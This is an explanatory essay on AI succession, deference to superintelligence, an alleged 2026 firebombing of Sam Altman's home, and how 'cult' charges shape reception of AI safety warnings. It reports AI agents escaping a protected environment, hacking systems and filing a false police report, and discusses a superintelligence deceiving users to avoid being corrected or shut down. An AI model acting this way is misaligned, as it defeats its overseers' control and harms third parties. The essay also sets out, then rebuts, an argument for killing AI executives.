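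The argument for succession has some force. If consciousness, knowledge and joy are what matter morally, it is hard to see why they should count only in human bodies. The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that favouring one's own species resembles favouring one's own race. Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006. He imagined benevolent and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be a fair question to ask anyone who sided with them.

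We can reject replacement without settling that disagreement. Singer's principle of equal consideration for other minds also protects the eight billion people who already exist. Supporters of succession often compare AI to humanity's children, but most parents who hope their children will outlive and surpass them would not agree to be killed by them. Nobody knows how to establish that a machine is conscious, so nobody could tell whether a successor met Faggella's own condition.

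Could a sufficiently intelligent AI settle the question by telling us that it would be a better successor? In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises a similar problem when he asks whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or it is good because they love it. If an AI recognises what is good, it should be able to give reasons that people can examine. If something becomes good only because the AI approves of it, the AI's intelligence is irrelevant. An essay from The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, concludes that people should pursue the good whether or not AI is a god.

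### Why many safety researchers reject deference too

People who fear superintelligence usually expect it to know far more than we do, but they object to obeying it because its goals may conflict with ours. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore know more than people and still give them advice that works against their interests. Yudkowsky once trusted that a superintelligence would discover the true morality, but he changed his mind for the same reason.

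Counting right answers can hide this danger. If a system could answer all 100 questions in the earlier example correctly but misled its user on five, she would get 95 right by always deferring to it, more than under any policy in the table. But the five errors would be deliberate, and they might be on the questions where an honest answer would lead her to change the system's goals or switch it off.

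An AI's good record doesn't rule out deception, and may make it easier. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 people used a chatbot that was right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer. It moved them strongly towards that answer. Members of Black Lotus made a similar mistake when they took Brent Dill's supposed insight as a reason to give him control over their lives.

Developers face the same danger when they train a model on people's ratings, because raters who can't tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing will reward both. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has asked researchers how to train a model this way when it has more expertise than its raters, even with other AI systems helping them.

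A person can reject deference to today's AI systems and still accept it for future ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed how to choose a superintelligence's values before it exists, and proposed a principle of "epistemic deference". Under this principle, people should defer to a superintelligence's opinions whenever feasible because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already suggested giving an AI the goal of working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and then helping to bring it about.

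Both proposals try to use a machine's superior knowledge while taking its aims from people, rather than treating whatever the machine wants as right. But people would have to get those aims right before they could safely rely on the machine's answer, and they might not be able to check it. If the machine reported that a wiser humanity would choose to be replaced, people would need some reason other than the machine's answer to believe it.

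## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had warned online that AI threatened humanity. The same day, Marc Andreessen blamed the people spreading such warnings for the attack. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges. Most of the published detail about his alleged actions comes from prosecutors.

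### The allegations and the case

The fullest account is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at 3:37 a.m. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At around 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

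The document had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the author wrote that he had killed or attempted to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter in which he told Altman to take it as "a sign from the divine" if he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. Villalobos included only what was needed to justify an arrest, so the affidavit isn't a complete account.

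Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, because US law classes the incendiary device as a firearm. Federal authorities labelled the attack domestic terrorism, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, but neither charge requires prosecutors to prove a terrorist motive.

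The state case is more serious. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that it includes two counts of attempted murder, one concerning Altman and the other a security guard. At a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that the defendant had spent weeks planning, rented a car, obtained a gun and driven from Texas. She said he wanted to kill the people in the house, or force them out and kill them as they left. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail. Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill, but said that throwing a firebomb at a house was extraordinary "no matter how incompetently" someone did it.

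His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She described him as a community college student who worked in a pizzeria, had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, so the prosecution could not check its account of his health.

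In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a plot, since a friend or relative might make the same request.

The latest reported hearing took place on 8 July. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis during the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis qualified him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

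### Thirty-four messages

About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his tone hardened over time, and that he wrote of "a race to the grave". On 3 December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." In a podcast interview in January he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky as an influence.

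PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that the suspect posted 34 messages, or about one every three weeks. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. Religion News Service reports that he mused in an anti-AI chat about violence against technology leaders. Both accounts could be true, because musing about violence is different from calling for it.

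PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. One of its moderators began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The group announced no new rules. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

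Five months earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a former organiser of Stop AI, another campaign group. Stop AI said that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. If the group's own account is accurate, its members put the safety of OpenAI's staff above loyalty to a colleague, which is the opposite of what people fear from a cult.

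### Who is to blame?

Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Three years earlier, he had complained that "this cult" had attracted industry experts and wealthy donors, according to Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that other Silicon Valley figures also accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

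The legal half of Andreessen's claim is weak. A jury convicted Manson of murder because he had directed his followers to kill. Since the Supreme Court decided *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, American law has protected even general advocacy of violence, unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A prediction that AI will kill everyone falls far short of incitement under that standard.

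Moral responsibility is harder to dismiss, because people can share the blame for harm they never intended. Suppose a doctor announces a deadly epidemic, and a frightened man attacks a neighbour he thinks is infected. If the warning was accurate, the doctor was right to give it. But if she had reason to expect such attacks, she should also have told people not to commit them. Someone who tells the public that everyone will die, and that a few named companies are responsible, has a similar duty to discourage violence.

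Yudkowsky accepted something like this duty three days after the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which argued at length that violence by individuals could not stop superintelligence. He wants an international treaty that would gather specialised AI chips in a limited number of supervised data centres. In 2023 he had written in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce such restrictions.

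Critics treat that sentence as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is different because people can learn the rules and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. The distinction is familiar, since nobody thinks supporters of income tax are urging people to rob their neighbours. His policy could still be terrible. He would threaten a data centre in nuclear-armed North Korea, betting that its leaders would not retaliate. That is a reason to oppose the treaty, but it doesn't make him an instigator of firebombings.

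He puts some of the blame on accelerationists. He says some of them invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. He also accuses opponents of regulation of insisting that anyone who really feared extinction would turn to violence. If they repeat this often enough, a desperate person might believe them, though there is no evidence that Moreno-Gama did. Andreessen is also poorly placed to complain about inflammatory language, since he wrote in his manifesto that it is a form of murder to block AI that could have prevented deaths. By his own standard, he would share responsibility if a reader attacked a regulator.

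Altman asked the public for a calmer debate. Platformer's column *Sam Altman's second thoughts* condemned the violence but also asked who had made the debate so heated.

### The argument for violence, and the replies

Critics of AI safety fear that some believers will reason like this:

1. Superintelligence will probably kill everyone, about eight billion people.
2. An act that lowers the probability of this by *r* therefore saves *r* × 8 billion lives on average.
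3. It is right to kill one person to save many.
4. Killing an AI executive is therefore right even if *r* is only one in a billion, since that would save eight lives on average.

Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that *r* is above zero. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon out of the air, but closing 5 per cent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

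This reply is strong against anyone who expects one attack to end AI development. It is less effective against someone who wants to buy time, because a short delay might give governments a chance to agree on a treaty. For that person the more important point is that violence makes a treaty less likely. Suppose that an attack reduces the risk of extinction by *a* through delay, but lowers the chance of a treaty by *t*, and that a treaty would reduce the risk by *e*. The net benefit is:

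*a* − *t* × *e*

If *a* is one in a million, *t* is one in ten thousand and *e* is one half, the attack does fifty times as much harm as good, not counting the harm to its victims.

There is some evidence that violence damages a cause. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune (2026) that she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about the suspect. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. However, most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, and groups may turn to violence because their cause already looks hopeless.

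Nobody can measure quantities as small as *a* and *t*, so a person who wants to justify an attack can pick numbers that justify it. That is a good reason to follow a rule against murder instead of calculating each time. Many people in history have been convinced that a killing would save the world, and hardly any of them were right. Someone who reaches the same conclusion should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, even if they can't find it. Brennan recommended "ethical injunctions" to rationalists for this reason after the deaths linked to the Zizians.

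Yudkowsky's argument that violence would be futile needs such a rule to support it. He contrasts AI with abortion, where an opponent who wins a ban in one state can expect fewer abortions. By that logic, an anti-abortion gunman who closed a clinic might achieve part of his aim, but murdering a doctor would still be wrong. Altman and the security guard had a right not to be killed, whatever the consequences for the AI industry.

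Yudkowsky also describes the reverse argument, that belief in extinction must be false because it could justify violence. He rightly calls this deranged. A sincere belief can be true even if it leads someone to do terrible things.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Yudkowsky notes that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere. That is broadly right, but the anti-nuclear movement had its own lone extremist. In December 1982 Norman Mayer, a 66-year-old campaigner, parked a van at the Washington Monument and threatened to blow it up unless the country held a debate on nuclear weapons. Police shot him dead and found no explosives. Five months later the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a freeze on nuclear weapons. The movement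 had millions of supporters, and few people thought Mayer represented it.

Climate campaigners faced an accusation much like Andreessen's. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put up a billboard in Chicago that presented Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, as a believer in global warming. The institute planned to use Manson's face as well. It took the billboard down within about a day, after its allies objected, and several corporate donors left.

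In both cases, the attempt to discredit a whole movement over one man's conduct largely failed. These are only two cases, though, and both movements could point to evidence that AI campaigners lack, such as the destruction of Hiroshima or the temperature record. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the public has to rely more on its impression of the people giving the warning.

### What one case can show about radicalisation

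If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama tried to kill someone because he feared extinction from AI. The case would show that such fear can lead to violence, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people are as frightened as he was, or how their rate of violence compares with that of other young men.

His illness makes it harder to tell what caused the attack. People with psychosis often build delusions out of whatever their culture is worried about, so fear of AI may have influenced whom he attacked without making him violent. About two months before he began seeing a psychiatrist, he wrote that it was time to act, but he may already have been ill, since people are often ill for a long time before they seek help. The planning that prosecutors describe doesn't rule out psychosis either, because people with delusions can still make practical arrangements such as renting a car.

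The evidence fits poorly with Andreessen's description of a cult and its followers. Moreno-Gama had little contact with PauseAI, and nobody there seems to have controlled his time, money or friendships. PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely by giving frightened people company and something useful to do. This is plausible, although Moreno-Gama had access to such a movement for two years. His case alone can't show how many other people it restrained.

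People can also turn to violence over AI without expecting the end of the world. Platformer reports that a few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. A note left at the scene read "no data centers".

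## How the cult charge affects the reception of AI safety arguments

Critics have compared AI safety arguments to a religion since the arguments reached a mass audience in 2023. Marc Andreessen later blamed an "apocalypse cult" for the attack on Sam Altman's home. It is less clear how much these comparisons have changed what people think of the arguments.

### The extinction statement and its critics

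In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with people who signed it and describes a wide range of concerns. James Koppel worried most about extinction. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, valued the letter because technology leaders were saying in public that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

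In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the warning no longer came only from rationalists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with the statement.

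Some editors were less receptive. In June the journal *Nature* called extinction stories "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, saying they drew attention away from real harms and helped technology firms attract investment. A *Washington Post* article in July quoted critics who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answered *Nature* with a principle from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He took commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the chance of disaster is around one in ten million per flight. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent, which is half a million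 times higher.

Price also warned against judging a message by its messenger. In 1986 engineers said that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and a NASA official replied that he was "appalled". The shuttle exploded the next day, killing its crew of seven. Price is not neutral, since he co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk with Jaan Tallinn, who also funds many rationalist projects. His principle shows why *Nature* needed to do more than attack motives, but it doesn't help a government decide how to respond to a 5 per cent risk.

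Some researchers dispute the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague notions obscured more urgent problems. This is a fair objection to the 5 per cent figure, but it is not a reason to prefer a figure near zero.

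OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 then led people to associate AI safety arguments with a faction. The directors who removed Altman said he had not been consistently candid with them, and they gave the public no safety argument for removing him. Because some of them had links to effective altruism, commentators described the removal as believers seizing a company. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision.

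### A book and its reviewers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual.

Newport objected that Yudkowsky, in an interview about the book, never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compared Yudkowsky to a scientist who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without saying why cloning one is likely. He also theorized that believers had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, then began asking after ChatGPT what would happen *when* it did, because this made them potential saviours of humanity.

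A safety researcher answered in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, people certainly should give talks about fences. He also thought Newport had misunderstood Yudkowsky's complaint about "Johnny-come-lately kids". Newport took it to mean that only the original believers were entitled to speak, but the researcher thought Yudkowsky was referring to people who had never heard of any AI except language models. If he is right, the idea that Yudkowsky leads a faith influenced how Newport understood an ordinary technical complaint.

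### Agents, a letter and a lawsuit

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI didn't notice for days. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists this incident and later ones in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

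These incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that AI will try to kill everyone. Anthropic examined four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, without trying to conceal anything.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI that month as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory.

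President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails." But his policy had softened less than his tone, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

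Amodei proposed a law that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

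Also in November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in California. Their complaint uses the companies' own warnings against them, quoting Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote. The court has not yet tested their claims, but consumer advocates are using an argument that critics had dismissed as a sect's doctrine.

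### Hype and cult are opposite accusations

Critics who call a warning hype accuse the speaker of insincerely exaggerating for money or influence, while those who call the speaker a cultist accuse them of believing too much. One person can't be guilty of both over the same claim, though a movement can include both salesmen and believers. Maréchal makes both accusations in one essay, describing the promise of superintelligence as typical Silicon Valley hype and then arguing that powerful people really believe it. The two accusations are consistent if some companies profit from other people's faith, but a critic who says so should explain who is selling and who believes.

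The accusations of hype and cultism also imply different behaviour, since a salesman should stop warning people once the warnings cost him money, while a believer should continue. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Many of the employees who signed the July letter presumably own shares that would be worth less if the industry slowed down. Both facts are evidence against the accusation of hype, although signing a letter requires little sacrifice.

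Other statements are weaker evidence of sincerity. In its November filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so a cynical company might have included the same warning as a sincere one.

The hype theory also works only if the warnings attract money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made more people afraid.

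"Regulatory capture" is a separate complaint, because a sincere believer can support a law that also helps his company. If safety testing cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing, and one with $100 million would spend 10 per cent, so Sacks has a point about fixed costs. But a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The complaint also has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

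### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

*Nature*'s claim about distraction is one of the few parts of this argument that researchers have tested directly. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none, and then asked everyone to rate various risks.

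The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the last experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the increase was 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People were still more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. The studies are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

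These surveys don't measure how institutions respond, however. A minister with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between issues, which survey participants don't have to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

### What the polls show

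Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its 2026 survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June, had 3,488 respondents.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
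| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could be sampling error. If the cult charge had made Americans more relaxed about AI, concern should have fallen after the OpenAI crisis, the book or the attack on Altman's home, but it didn't. However, the survey question is about AI in daily life, not extinction, and Pew Research Center links the growing wariness partly to jobs. The 2026 survey also came just before the July break-out, so it doesn't capture reactions to that.

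Extinction is a hard subject to campaign on, whoever raises it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

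Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand safety rules, so the result was inconvenient for allies who prefer to talk about extinction. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond better to dangers they can relate to their own lives. None of these explanations depends on people having heard the cult charge. The method measures only which messages people prefer, and the least popular of the six could still persuade some of them.

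### Does the charge make the source less credible?

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of the cult charge. To do so, researchers would need to give all participants the same warning about AI, tell a random half that critics consider the speaker's movement a cult, and compare how worried the two groups were afterwards. Existing studies vary the speaker, the label or the topic, but usually change something else at the same time.

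The charge of cultism could in principle work by removing a warning's value as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 9, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn of one if the danger is real as if it is not. The warning should raise her estimate to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If she learns that the expert would have given the same warning regardless, out of faith or greed, she should return to 10 per cent. The charges of hype and cultism have the same effect here, although they are opposite accusations. Neither gives her a reason to go below 10 per cent, unless she also accepts something like Cegłowski's outside argument that false beliefs are more likely to take a religious form.

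Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest test of a change of speaker, two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script gave the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script replaced the three men with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. This had a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

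That fits the idea that an incident persuades people who don't trust the messenger. But Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. Participants may also have distrusted the three men because they are billionaires selling AI, which is closer to the hype charge than to the cult charge.

Other studies of speakers have similar problems. *Paper Summary* describes a study that showed Americans and Dutch people media items about extinction, including a video of Musk and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking. The items differed in content as well as speaker.

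In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, tested whether what experts read affected their beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people in AI and received 111 responses. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Two were warnings about AI, one by the eminent computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The third was an older warning about technology in general, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. The choice of passage made no significant difference to what participants believed afterwards.

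This result does not show that the author never matters. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per passage, and a study of that size would usually miss any difference smaller than about one point on Field's five-point scale. Experts who already have firm views may also be the hardest to persuade with a short reading.

In March 2026 Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard, and Kestin, a physicist, raised objections to his arguments. Of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before became more worried, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

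Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, it had no control group, and people who attend a lecture on extinction are unusual. The study still shows that a speaker from the institute at the centre of the cult charge can persuade willing newcomers in about an hour.

### Group identity

People may also reject an argument because of who makes it. Kagan-Kans argues in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) that the political left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI at the same time. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says that the left has "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-term future. If left-wing readers associate superintelligence with Musk or the early Extropians, they might dismiss the idea along with the people.

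This is plausible for magazine writers and activists, but ordinary voters seem less divided. In the dial tests, both liberals and conservatives accepted specific rules, such as mandatory incident reporting and an emergency off switch. Conservatives disliked the general idea of "more regulation", and liberals doubted that companies would obey it. These are familiar political attitudes that people can hold without having any opinion of rationalists.

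Field found that experts fall into two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that expects it to become an uncontrollable agent. He worries that the debate is becoming tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". Yet the beliefs within each camp fit together logically. For example, someone who thinks people can always switch an AI off has a good reason to think the risks are overstated, whichever tribe they belong to.

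Some safety groups have begun looking for new messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who made videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on warning the public about rogue AI. These creators may reach viewers who would never read LessWrong. But if the problem is the message, as Trippenbach's results suggest, changing the messenger won't be enough.

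### Jargon and labels

Schneier on Security (2023) complained that rival AI factions were producing "a cacophony of coded language". Unfamiliar terms can make a group sound like a sect, and Field's survey shows that even specialists are unfamiliar with some AI safety terms. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes how agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The figure was 77 per cent for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal about what humanity would want if it knew more.

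Field suspects that much expert scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this literature. Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. 51 per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many experts accepted the idea without knowing its name.

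Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, tested the labels on the general public. In a study of about 2,100 American adults, some people saw only a term, some only a description and some both. Longtermism did badly in all three cases. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular, while "existential security" did poorly as a term, although its description was very similar. In a second study, of about 1,200 British adults, AI safety was among the best-liked causes. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70 per cent of people would prefer even the second least popular item over longtermism.

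Traders on a prediction market wrongly expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" to AI safety. Their mistake suggests that people close to the movement may overestimate how strange AI safety sounds to everyone else. The studies can't show how readers would respond to a newspaper report that longtermists fund AI safety, because nobody told the participants about this funding.

### Enthusiasts who promise too much

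Warnings about superintelligence and advertisements for it often share the premise that AI will soon be enormously powerful. If people catch enthusiasts exaggerating, they may discount the warnings too. One of Field's respondents complained that his passage resembled the thinking in Ray Kurzweil's books, in which a computer with as many transistors as a brain has neurons must be as intelligent as a person. Another said that extrapolating the shrinking of transistors in this way would lead to impossibly small ones.

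In the dial tests, people also disbelieved an optimistic script that promised miraculous gains in health, food and wealth. But the same audiences took the story of the break-out seriously, accepting a warning when it was tied to an event that had already happened. Before August, many had regarded catastrophe as science fiction. Afterwards they still mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but as comparisons with something real.

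Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, makes a similar distinction in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He accepts that AI systems can hack their way out of confinement, but he rejects stories in which they go on to design a supervirus, because he thinks such stories spread fear without suggesting realistic policies.

### Critics who argue about the forecast

Critics can reject predictions of imminent superintelligence without diagnosing the people who make them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

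Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic might reply that AI can speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle but think the argument should go further, and they ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They criticise AI executives for ignoring such obstacles, and say that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake when they treat slower AI progress as the main way to protect society.

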